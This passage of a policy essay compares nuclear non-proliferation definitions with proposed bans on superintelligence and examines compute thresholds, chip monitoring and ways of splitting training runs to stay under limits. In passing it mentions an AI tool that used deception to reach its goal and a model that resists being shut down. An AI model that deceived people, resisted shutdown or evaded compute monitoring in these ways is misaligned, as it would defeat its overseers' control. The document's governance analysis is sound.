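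A test ban also draws the line very late, because a state can build a simple bomb without testing it. Garwin thought skipping the test was easier with the gun design than with implosion. A test ban prohibits the one event that is easy to see but doesn't restrict nearly all the preparation, so it supplements the NPT but could not replace it.

### Judging the whole pattern

Dalton and colleagues spent six years on a way to assess a country's entire nuclear programme. They call it a firewall, after the software that separates safe from dangerous network traffic. It covers four technical areas: producing fissile material, developing a warhead, fitting it to a missile or aircraft, and preparing the armed forces to use it. According to VCDNP, they told a seminar that the method had about 50 technical indicators, along with contextual ones such as a country's record with inspectors.

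The line could also be drawn at military preparations. According to the paper, these have often begun several years before a country had a weapon, so that the army would be ready in time. They are a less obvious choice because they seem to come last. But a special missile unit or training in how to store warheads can be an early sign, and is hard to explain as scientific curiosity.

The method's central tool is the "5Cs". The IAEA already checks whether a state's declarations are *complete* and *correct*. The firewall adds *compatibility* (whether an activity's scale, timing and cost fit its stated purpose), *cohesion* (whether separate activities fit together as a route to a bomb) and *consistency* (whether the programme has the normal features of a civil one, such as a safety regulator and liability insurance). A missing feature can be more revealing than a suspicious one. For example,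 a country enriching uranium for power stations should also be building somewhere to turn it into fuel.

#### One activity, worked through

Suppose a country develops compact neutron generators and says they are for oil-well logging, in which an instrument is lowered into a borehole to find out what the rock contains. Logging tools do use such generators, but some nuclear weapons use similar ones to start the chain reaction.

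An analyst would first check compatibility. If the generator times its burst much more precisely than any logging tool requires, or costs far more than an oil company would pay, the oil-logging explanation is weak. To check consistency, the analyst would look for a business around the device, with investment, customers, certified products and an oilfield. A workshop with none of these is suspicious even if the hardware is ordinary.

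Cohesion depends on what else the country is doing. The authors list eight kinds of warhead work, including detonators, high explosives and implosion modelling, and think a country working on all eight deserves far more scrutiny than a country working on only one or two. The IAEA's checks for completeness and correctness would add little here, because a generator that runs on deuterium and tritium contains no nuclear material that a state must declare.

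The same generator could come out of this looking harmless or alarming. AMAD's explosively driven source would have failed at the first step.

#### From analysis to rules

The firewall sorts activities into green (peaceful), yellow (dual-use) and red (exclusively or strongly associated with weapons). Under the proposal, states could turn this into a norm that puts red activities off limits to non-nuclear-weapon states. But a state could do some red work if it first gave convincing reassurance, which would in effect make the work yellow. Red is therefore closer to a presumption of guilt than to a ban, much like Eldon Greenberg's proposal for judging intent.

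The table below shows how each of three rules would probably treat AMAD, if the IAEA's findings are right. None of the three applied to Iran in 2003.

| AMAD strand | Pelindaba's research ban | Section T | Firewall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium metal and core | Covered if meant for a bomb | Not listed | Red for machining shells or hemispheres |
| Detonators | Depends on purpose | Only in a multipoint system | Probably yellow |
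| Multipoint initiation | Depends on purpose | Forbidden without approval | Probably yellow |
| Hydrodynamic tests | Covered if they imitate a bomb core | Only the cameras and X-ray equipment | Red |
| Neutron initiator | Covered | Forbidden | Red |
| Computer modelling | Covered | Forbidden for models of a device | Red |
| Missile re-entry vehicle | Outside, as a delivery system | Not listed | Red |
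| Test-site preparation | Probably covered | Not listed | Red |

The firewall is stricter than Section T about missiles and test sites, but more lenient about explosives, because it puts the design and manufacture of non-nuclear components in the yellow group. Section T's approach to explosives seems better, because multipoint systems have so few civil users that requiring each one to get permission is not much of a burden.

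The authors also built a trial algorithm that produces two scores. One measures latent capability by combining how useful each activity is for a weapon with how far the country has got. The other measures how well the activities fit their stated purposes, with adjustments for certain revealing pairs of activities. Keeping the scores separate is sensible. Japan would score high on capability, but most of its work fits a large power industry. Iran in 2002 had little capability, but its warhead work fit no civil purpose. The authors think such a mismatch is a more useful warning than capability when a country is still years from a bomb.

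They report testing and refining the method on historical cases, but they don't publish which cases they used or how each one scored, so it's hard to know how early the firewall would have flagged AMAD or how many innocent programmes it would also have flagged. They accept more false alarms than a court would because they want an alarm to start a conversation, not to trigger punishment by itself.

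They also want the method to be neutral between countries, but some of the contextual factors make that difficult. International isolation and a hostile neighbour both count against a state. These may well predict interest in a bomb, but an isolated government would reasonably object that it was being penalised for having enemies. The paper also leaves out some technical details, partly so that a proliferator can't game the method. A state can't be expected to obey a rule it isn't allowed to read in full, so the firewall is more useful for deciding whom to question than for defining an offence.

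### Stopping just short of a bomb

All these rules are hard to apply to a threshold state, because it could have a bomb within three to six months but has not decided to build one. Levite and Dalton distinguish the threshold from two other conditions that people often confuse with it.

*Latency* is capability that builds up without any plan for a weapon, usually as a side effect of a civil programme. Japan has separated plutonium since the 1970s and could probably build a bomb within months, but Levite and Dalton see little public evidence that it has a plan to. A state that is *hedging* deliberately develops relevant abilities so that it can choose later whether to build a weapon. A threshold state, which is at the most advanced stage of hedging, also has a plan for turning its capabilities into weapons quickly and some idea of how to use its position for political ends in the meantime.

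There is also an upper limit, since a state that has made fissile cores and weapon components has passed the threshold even if it has not assembled them. India and Pakistan were in this position in the 1990s, hours or days from a working bomb. This is close to Foster's limit, since he counted making parts useful only in a bomb as manufacture.

So the definition combines a time limit with a judgement about intent. A latent state and a threshold state can be equally close to a bomb and differ only in their plans. A definition based on capability alone would avoid judging intent, but it would count Japan as a threshold state, which few governments would accept.

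Even the time a state needs to build a bomb is hard to measure. Analysts usually calculate how long it would take to produce enough fissile material for one bomb, because that is the easiest part to observe. The calculation leaves out the warhead, the missile and the military preparations. People inside a programme can also misjudge the time, as Saddam Hussein's scientists did when they promised him faster progress than was technically possible.

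A clear line may also go unenforced. In 2012 Benjamin Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that 20 percent enrichment was Israel's red line for Iran. Iran later enriched to 60 percent, and Israel did not attack until June 2025. Levite and Dalton think Israel attacked only after apparently concluding that Iran was moving beyond the threshold.

#### Why not ban it?

Levite and Dalton think a ban on threshold status would be infeasible politically, legally and technically. The legal difficulty is that many governments joined the NPT because it left them the option of building a bomb in an emergency, as Australia's calculations in 1968 illustrate. A new ban would take away an option these governments believe they were promised.

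States without nuclear weapons already complain that the five nuclear powers have not disarmed, and they would resist further limits on themselves. They also see the United States treating its allies unequally, since it agreed to Japan's enrichment and reprocessing in 1988 but has not given South Korea the same permission. There is also a technical difficulty, because nobody has an agreed way of measuring how close a state is to a weapon.

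These are good reasons to doubt that a worldwide ban is coming soon. But Levite and Dalton go too far when they write that no international convention currently prohibits threshold status. They say themselves that a threshold state needs a programme to develop a warhead, and a party to Pelindaba or the Central Asian treaty may not even do research on one. Pelindaba needed 28 ratifications to take effect and the Central Asian treaty has five parties, so at least 33 states have accepted such a ban. Most of them gave up very little, since they had no weapons programme and the treaties still allow them to enrich uranium. Even so, states can write this kind of ban, and some will sign it while threshold status is still of little value to them.

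Levite and Dalton would ask more of states as they get closer to a nuclear weapon, rather than impose a ban. A country that enriches uranium above 20 percent or separates plutonium would have to accept special transparency rules, keep its stocks below an agreed limit and show a real commercial need. States could agree to phase out converting fissile material to metal and casting it, with a few exceptions. For weaponization, Levite and Dalton suggest a standing investigative body under the Security Council, modelled on the commissions that searched Iraq for banned weapons. They don't expect quick agreement, given the rivalry among the major powers.

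## What would a norm against superintelligence bids forbid, and to whom?

The proposals made since 2025 would forbid different things, from finishing a superintelligence to improving a model's hacking skills. Their definitions also differ so much that a leading AI model of 2026 might already be illegal under one proposal and well within the limits of another. None was in force as a binding ban in early December 2026.

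### What each proposal targets

The shortest proposal is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the full text, which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The Statement doesn't define "development" or name anyone to enforce the prohibition. Those omissions are reasonable in a petition, but a treaty drafter would still have to decide what counts as "development", the same problem that "manufacture" poses in the NPT.

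*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text of MIRI's draft treaty. Under Article I, each party "does not develop, deploy, or seek to develop or deploy" artificial superintelligence (ASI). The word "seek" extends the ban to attempts, which the NPT covers only in its clause on assistance. The article also forbids a party to carry out or allow work that would "materially advance toward ASI as described in this Agreement". The phrase "as described in this Agreement" ties this ban to later articles on training runs and research. Without it, a government could accuse a rival of a violation over almost any improvement in computing.

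This article only loosely resembles Article I of the NPT, which MIRI describes as its model. Article I binds only the five nuclear-weapon states and forbids them from arming others. MIRI's article applies to every party's own work, including that of the United States and China, so it avoids the double standard that India and Brazil objected to in 1968.

Scher and colleagues also want the treaty to prevent superintelligence "from being made accidentally". William Foster could rely heavily on purpose when he explained the NPT, because nobody builds an implosion bomb by accident. But a company might train a model for ordinary commercial reasons and find that its abilities went well beyond what anyone had planned, and a purpose test would miss this. MIRI's draft covers such cases by requiring the parties to assume that any developer that exceeds the treaty's training limits without authorisation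 aims to create superintelligence. This rule is harsher than Eldon Greenberg's proposal for nuclear work, which lets a state answer suspicion with a reasonable civilian justification.

The British campaign group ControlAI goes into more detail about the steps before superintelligence in its draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in Parliament on 8 September 2026. The draft covers three kinds of precursor. Resources are inputs such as computing power. Skills are model abilities that suggest superintelligence is near, and the draft lists four: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. Accelerants are research goals that would make superintelligence much more likely, above all the automation of AI research.

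ControlAI's draft makes it a crime to work intentionally on developing superintelligence or making it easier to develop, or to recklessly risk doing either. Work designed to materially improve a precursor skill counts as making it easier. The maximum penalty is life imprisonment for a person and, for a company, a fine of £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Developers can't defend themselves by saying they meant to do good, or that the work was "an adjunct to research for other purposes". ControlAI therefore rejects the dual-use defence that American officials were careful to preserve for nuclear work in 1968.

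US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill on 23 September 2026 to ban superintelligence. According to their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would forbid any "person or entity" to develop or deploy superintelligence, and individuals who did so could face up to 20 years in prison. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people and modify their own functions. In an Associated Press story, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, Cappelletti (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass Congress.

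The British government prefers a principle to a ban. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill, but the government refused, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that it was considering narrower measures on national security. On 30 November Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. Its core principle is that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" (Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*). Developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how they manage those risks. The announcement contains no ban on superintelligence. The principle would allow a superintelligence that people could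 reliably control, but not a much weaker model that resisted being shut down.

#### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect that if any state makes an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", its rivals will respond with preventive sabotage. The rivals might start by covertly spoiling a training run and could eventually bomb a data centre. Each state holds back because it expects to lose its project otherwise. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

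This is a prediction and a strategy that no treaty backs, but it would work like a norm if states believed it. It punishes dominance, so states that built superintelligence together and shared control of it might not provoke an attack. A single state could provoke one even with a system that fell short of superintelligence, if that system threatened its rivals' nuclear deterrents.

When states enforce the norm by sabotage, each rival decides for itself what counts as a bid. Hendrycks and his co-authors recognised that states would need to distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable uses of AI. But the chips and most of the training are the same for both, and a government that mistakes an acceptable project for a bid attacks another country's property. Sabotage probably needs a clear definition of a bid even more than a treaty does, because a state that feared losing a race within months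 would not spend twenty years arguing about it, as diplomats did over Iran's centrifuges.

| Proposal | What it targets | What counts as superintelligence | Whom it binds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Development | Significantly better than all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks | Nobody in particular | Petition |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Developing it, seeking to, or permitting steps towards it | Able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity | States, which must control their companies | Draft by a nonprofit |
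| *Superintelligence Strategy* | A state's bid for AI dominance | Vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks | States | Strategy paper |
| ControlAI's UK bill | Development, and work on precursors | Able to damage UK security seriously by defeating its authorities | People, companies and the Crown | Bill without government support |
| Sanders and Casar's US bill | Development, deployment and precursor characteristics | Matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | Any "person or entity" | Bill with long odds |
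| Manchester Compact | Loss of human control | No definition | G20 governments, if they agree | Aim for 2027 |

### Testing the definitions on present systems

By late 2026, AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics, but they did not surpass people at every task. They are a useful test case because a sensible definition should at least make clear whether they qualify.

The definitions that mention all cognitive tasks do give an answer, which is that these systems are not superintelligent. But that answer might not change even if the systems became much more capable. A model could be far better than any person at hacking, persuasion and AI research and still fail at a visual puzzle that a child finds easy. Under a strict reading of "all", this one weakness would keep it lawful. The Statement's preamble, quoted in Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence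 For Now*, is a little looser, with "essentially all cognitive tasks". But it also requires a system to outperform "all humans", so the comparison is with the best specialist in each field, and somebody would still have to decide which tasks to count.

Any such test also comes late, because an examiner can find out that a model beats everyone at everything only after a developer has trained it. Scher and colleagues want to halt well before that point, while AI still can't automate AI research. They point out that once a dangerous model exists, governments must control how people run it as well as how they train new ones, which takes much more intrusive monitoring.

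The US bill has the opposite problem. Under the sponsors' summary, a system qualifies as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A general-purpose model that writes software, translates and proves theorems arguably does this already, especially compared with an ordinary adult. The two news reports give the test as *exceeding* human ability, which would set a higher threshold. Casar said that the bill would not pause all AI systems and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs, but with "match" in the text, a prosecutor could argue that the best medical research assistants were superintelligent.

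The bill's precursor characteristics may also cover existing systems. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, a legal news article, mentions a case in which an AI tool used deception to reach its objective. If one such episode is enough to show a capacity to deceive humans, the ban would remove many products from the market.

MIRI and ControlAI define superintelligence by the harm it could do, not by the number of tasks it can perform. A system that could defeat an army qualifies even if it writes bad poetry, while a program that only proves theorems or reads scans does not. This seems closer to what people are worried about. But nobody can test directly whether a system could destroy humanity, so an examiner has to rely on signs such as skill at hacking, and the definition does little to help decide which systems qualify.

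ControlAI's version may also cover systems that fall short of superintelligence. It applies to any AI system that can seriously damage British security because it can "circumvent" or "subvert" the government, the armed forces, the intelligence services or the police. A very good autonomous hacking program might do that without being superhuman at anything else. There is a decent case for banning such a program, but that wouldn't be a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* contains yet another definition, under which a system must be able to compromise national security by itself, escape oversight and "upend international stability".

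Useful tools are most at risk from the list of precursor skills. Suppose a security company improves a model that breaks into clients' networks, with their permission, to find weaknesses they can fix. The same model could break in without permission, so the company has intentionally improved a precursor skill, and its directors would have to rely on a court reading the offence narrowly. An AI agent that runs an online shop and reinvests the profits is acquiring financial resources. Even a model that designs delivery drones could count, because the fourth skill includes developing robotic systems "capable of causing physical harm".

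When ministers prescribe precautions for developers, the draft requires them to explain why these restrict no more than necessary, and the burden must be proportionate to the risk. Those protections cover the precautions, but the main offence has no matching exception for defensive or commercial work. The Chemical Weapons Convention is better designed here, because listing a chemical does not make it illegal, and a factory can handle a listed chemical for a legitimate purpose.

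### States and companies

Article II of the NPT binds governments. That mostly suited nuclear weapons programmes, because governments ran them, although companies often helped. AMAD, for example, bought equipment through ostensibly private firms. But companies build the leading AI models, and a government may find out what a model can do only after its developer has.

Egypt, then called the United Arab Republic, proposed an amendment to the draft NPT that dealt with private firms, and both superpowers refused it, as the Egyptian diplomat Mohamed Shaker recounts in his 1980 history of the negotiations. The refusal left the treaty without an express duty on governments to police firms or outlaw bomb-making by people on their territory. It doesn't show that firms were meant to be free to make bombs, since negotiators turn down clauses they think redundant as well as clauses they dislike. The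 treaty does bar a non-nuclear-weapon state from receiving a bomb "from any transferor whatsoever", which includes a company. Under the general law of state responsibility, a government is usually responsible for a company's conduct only if it directed or controlled that conduct.

Later agreements filled this gap. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 requires its members to "prohibit and prevent" forbidden work anywhere under their jurisdiction, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to make the work it forbids a crime. The importance of the nuclear gap became clear when the smuggling network that had supplied Iran was exposed, because much of its business went through private companies. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass laws against private attempts to make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

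MIRI's draft follows this later model. Each party "prohibits and prevents" the development of superintelligence within its borders and jurisdiction, and may not permit activities that advance towards it. An accuser would only have to show that the forbidden work took place on a government's territory and that the government allowed it. They would not have to prove that the government was secretly directing the company involved, which is usually the hardest thing to show about a front company.

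The draft is less clear about a government that didn't know about a project. Read strictly, "prevents" makes a state responsible for any project it fails to stop, even one that a company hid from careful inspectors. On a milder reading, the state has to take all reasonable measures and is not at fault if they fail, which is how the International Court of Justice read the duty to prevent genocide in 2007. The milder reading would be fairer for deciding who broke the treaty, but a state could comply with it and still fail to stop a project, and MIRI believes a single success by anyone would be catastrophic. Scher and colleagues therefore add chip tracking and other checks, which would leave governments fewer excuses for not knowing.

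Domestic bills bind companies easily but may leave out the state. ControlAI's draft expressly binds the Crown, so the Ministry of Defence could not run a project that is forbidden to companies. The US summary uses the phrase "person or entity", which is weaker because American courts normally presume that "person" in a statute does not include the federal government. Congress would need more explicit wording to stop a military project.

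The offences in ControlAI's draft apply only to work in the United Kingdom, but work counts if a substantial part of its technical or organisational steps takes place there. A laboratory that kept its managers in London and rented computers abroad could still be covered, but one that moved its whole project overseas would not be. For this reason the draft would also require ministers to seek a worldwide agreement.

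### The case against a norm

The most direct objection to these definitions is that they are vague. In December 2025 the British minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" around superintelligence (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Politicians also use the word for different things. Donald Trump said in September 2026 that he would call AI in general "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. Critics can argue that if governments can't define what is forbidden, honest researchers will avoid lawful work and determined ones will claim that the ban doesn't apply to them.

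MIRI's proposal keeps the definition of superintelligence loose but defines the earlier steps precisely, with limits on computation that a technical body can revise. This is a good reply to the complaint that nobody could know the rules, but people can still dispute where the limits should be, and developers who stay below them can still make progress with better methods. The complaint is more serious for the two national bills, because they would send people to prison under definitions that experts could reasonably apply differently.

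The largest drawback of a ban is probably the loss of benefits. Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would give up beneficial AI capabilities and impose costs on industry and financial markets, but argue that people could keep using existing models and that the treaty would exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology. This would make up for only part of the loss. The recent results in mathematics came largely from general-purpose models, and banning more capable ones would give up whatever they might have done in medicine and science.

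Whether this sacrifice is justified depends on how likely disaster is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least that chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at all tasks. Most respondents put the chance lower. Still, someone who thought it was 2 percent could reasonably support a ban, since people tolerate only much smaller risks from nuclear power stations. The stronger disagreement is about whether a ban would reduce the risk, and whether a measure that required less sacrifice would work as well.

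Scher and colleagues see problems with two less demanding alternatives. They argue that a government that waits for proof of danger may act too late, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a dangerous ability. They also doubt that building defences, as societies do against most dangerous technologies, would be enough, because some attacks, such as those with biological weapons, are much easier to carry out than to stop. Even people who share the worry disagree about the remedy. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach is necessary".

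Opponents also say that a country that stops alone hands the lead to its rivals. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI. Advocates of a treaty largely agree that stopping alone would give up the lead. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. They concluded that the United States and China must stop together. The proposal is coherent, but it depends on two governments that had not shown much interest in it. The objection is harder to answer for a national ban, unless the ban is a step towards an agreement.

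The last objection is that governments enforcing a norm would have to track chips, watch training runs and monitor researchers, and some would misuse this power. Scher and colleagues concede the danger but think the present course is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. Their comparison assumes that those people could control it, which MIRI considers unlikely with present methods. If they could not, extinction would largely replace concentrated power as the danger, so the reply is most convincing to readers who think superintelligence is achievable and controllable. Those readers have the least reason to want a ban and might prefer rules about who controls the system.

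## Can a training run be defined as a bid?

A treaty can define a forbidden training run far more precisely than the NPT defines "manufacture", because developers can estimate before a run starts how many operations it will take. But that count is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do, and it becomes a worse guide every year. It is also weak evidence of what the developer wanted.

### Counting the operations

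A language model learns from text that its developers have split into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Engineers call the numbers that training adjusts the model's parameters. For each token, a standard model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations, which gives a simple estimate:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

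PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* gives the European Commission's example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Training it would take about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP (6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion).

When a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, the formula's result depends on which parameters are counted. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Using the smaller count gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is close to the estimate that Scher and colleagues use. Using the larger count gives 6 × 10^25 FLOP, eighteen times too high. A treaty would have to specify which count to use, because some legal thresholds lie between the two results.

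Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, their top speed, the running time and the share of that speed they achieved. That share is often uncertain. *Thomson* (2026), one developer's attempt to follow the EU's version of this method, puts it at 85 percent for one stage of training but at 35 percent, give or take 16.5 points, for another. An error of that size hardly matters when limits are a factor of ten apart, but it would matter a great deal to a developer just below a limit.

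### MIRI's limits

| Limit in MIRI's draft | What it does |
|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Developers must report larger runs in advance and get approval |
| 10^23 FLOP | Bans larger post-training runs, including on models that predate the treaty |
| 10^24 FLOP | Bans larger training runs |
| 16 H100-equivalents | Governments must move larger chip clusters into monitored facilities |

The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a little below the training compute of two models that were near the frontier in 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. It does not consider the frontier models of the time dangerous in the relevant sense, but sets the limit lower to leave room for better methods. It describes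 the limit as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough to train a superintelligence.

The treaty includes a post-training limit because many models would predate it. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download some of these models, and governments can't recall the copies, but they can try to limit how much further people improve them.

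For a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to show inspectors its code and training data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing, on site, after checking that it used only techniques from an approved list. The draft's exceptions for narrow uses would let the technical body allow some runs above the ban's limit.

The chip limit is meant to make the training limits hard to evade. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second, and 40 percent is a plausible share of that speed to achieve in practice. Sixteen of them would then manage

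16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations per second.

At that rate a cluster takes about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, six months to reach 10^23 and five years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues assume lower-precision arithmetic, which roughly doubles the speed, and chips running at 50 percent of peak speed, so they get about a week for 10^22 and two years for 10^24. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore pass the reporting limit within weeks, but would need two to five years to break the ban.

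Sixteen chips is also a very small cluster for inspectors to find, so the number suits the arithmetic of training better than it suits inspection. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could easily find 100,000 chips in one place and could probably find 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult. MIRI concedes that governments probably can't reliably monitor clusters of 16.

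The draft's definitions set limits for each "training run" but don't say whether several runs on the same model count together. A developer who improved a model in ten steps of 9 × 10^21 FLOP could claim to have stayed under the reporting limit every time. States can make the same kind of argument about the NPT because it doesn't define "manufacture", though a drafter could fix the training-run definitions with one sentence.

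### Thresholds that only trigger duties

Existing laws use higher numbers, and none of them makes a large training run illegal.

According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the EU's AI Act treats 10^23 FLOP of training compute as a sign that a model is general-purpose, and so subject to duties such as keeping technical documentation. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of expecting to reach it, and must assess and reduce the risks. The developer can contest the presumption, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

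These rules have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company may train a model with more than 10^25 operations as long as it meets its duties.

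California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including later fine-tuning. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and it requires reports of serious safety incidents. In July 2026, MIRI still described 10^26 FLOP as the highest threshold any regulator used.

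The Commission's example model, at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, would fall below both European thresholds, but under MIRI's draft its developer would have needed permission from two governments. A new DeepSeek-R1 would be illegal under the draft but would not reach the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

GPT-4 was the first model above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and by 2025 there were about 30. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens more would probably pass it within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to spare local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

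No single computation threshold can work for long both for a regulator who wants to pick out the few most advanced models and for a treaty meant to stop anyone building a dangerous one. The regulator's threshold has to rise because the computation used to train frontier language models grows about fivefold a year (Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*), while the treaty's has to fall because developers can do more with the same computation each year.

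### How fast a fixed limit loses its meaning

Researchers measure this loss by how quickly the computation needed for a given level of ability falls, and their estimates vary widely. The usual older figure is a threefold fall each year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6. Direct comparisons between models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) range from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10. The research group Epoch AI also estimates about tenfold, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. The highest of the main estimates, 16 to 60, comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training.

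The table shows what three of these rates would do to MIRI's limits if progress continued unchecked.

| Yearly gain | Needed in one year for what now takes 10^24 FLOP | Needed in two years | Time until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 4.2 years |
| 10× | 10^23 | 10^22 | 2 years |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10^22 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 1.1 years |

The last column matters most because nobody would be checking runs below 10^22 FLOP. The same times apply to larger runs, so if efficiency gains are tenfold a year, a lawful run of 10^24 FLOP could match one of today's 10^26 FLOP runs after two years.

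MIRI's safety margin is much smaller than that. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation as the ban allows. If better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year, they would close that gap in about 15 months. If they cut it by a factor of ten, they would close it in about seven. MIRI published the draft in November 2025 and imagined it might take effect one or two years later. If governments adopted the same limit in December 2026, developers could probably already match DeepSeek-R1 without exceeding it.

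There are good reasons to distrust the faster estimates. Epoch AI notes that researchers often don't know how much computation went into a model, and that developers can tune a model to score well on tests without making it much more useful. Fitting a trend line to a few models has occasionally produced absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year.

The gains might not continue under a limit. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 may come from two changes that help large runs much more than small ones. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. In small experiments, it was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If most gains work like this, a ban on large runs would also slow much of the progress that makes the ban less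 effective. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates to 10^23. Epoch AI also thinks that better training data explains a lot of the progress, and good data probably helps small models too.

A defender of a fixed limit can reasonably reject the 60-fold figure, but the assumption of no erosion is much harder to justify. Even at the threefold figure, the limit would need constant revision.

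### What the count leaves out

The formula for training computation works best for a model that simply learns from text. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of post-training, the model tries many answers, something scores them, and training strengthens whatever led to good scores. Generating and scoring the answers also takes computation. The developer in *Thomson* used 32 extra chips to run the scoring models and included them in its total. MIRI's draft counts reinforcement learning as training but doesn't specify whether the scoring counts.

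Post-training also weakens the link between size and ability. OpenAI used less training computation for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into post-training a smaller model (Epoch AI's *AI software progress*). A ranking by FLOP would put the older model first. Fine-tuning, a light form of post-training, typically takes less than 1 percent of the original run's computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). One percent of a 10^25 FLOP run is 10^23, which is MIRI's limit, so people could still do most ordinary fine-tuning on all but the largest existing models.

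A bigger gap is that training limits don't count computation at the time of use. A model can often do better by reasoning for longer, or by making many attempts and keeping the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training for a single attempt takes only 10^24 with enough repeated attempts. If anything like this is right, a developer could make up a hundredfold difference in training without breaking any training limit. The paper found that no existing threshold law attaches duties to computation at the time of use.

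In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a co-author of MIRI's draft, argues that if dangerous abilities require an enormous amount of computation at each use, only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be watching those. Barnett worries more about a model that is dangerous without so much computation at each use. Developers may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but they can then run it on a few.

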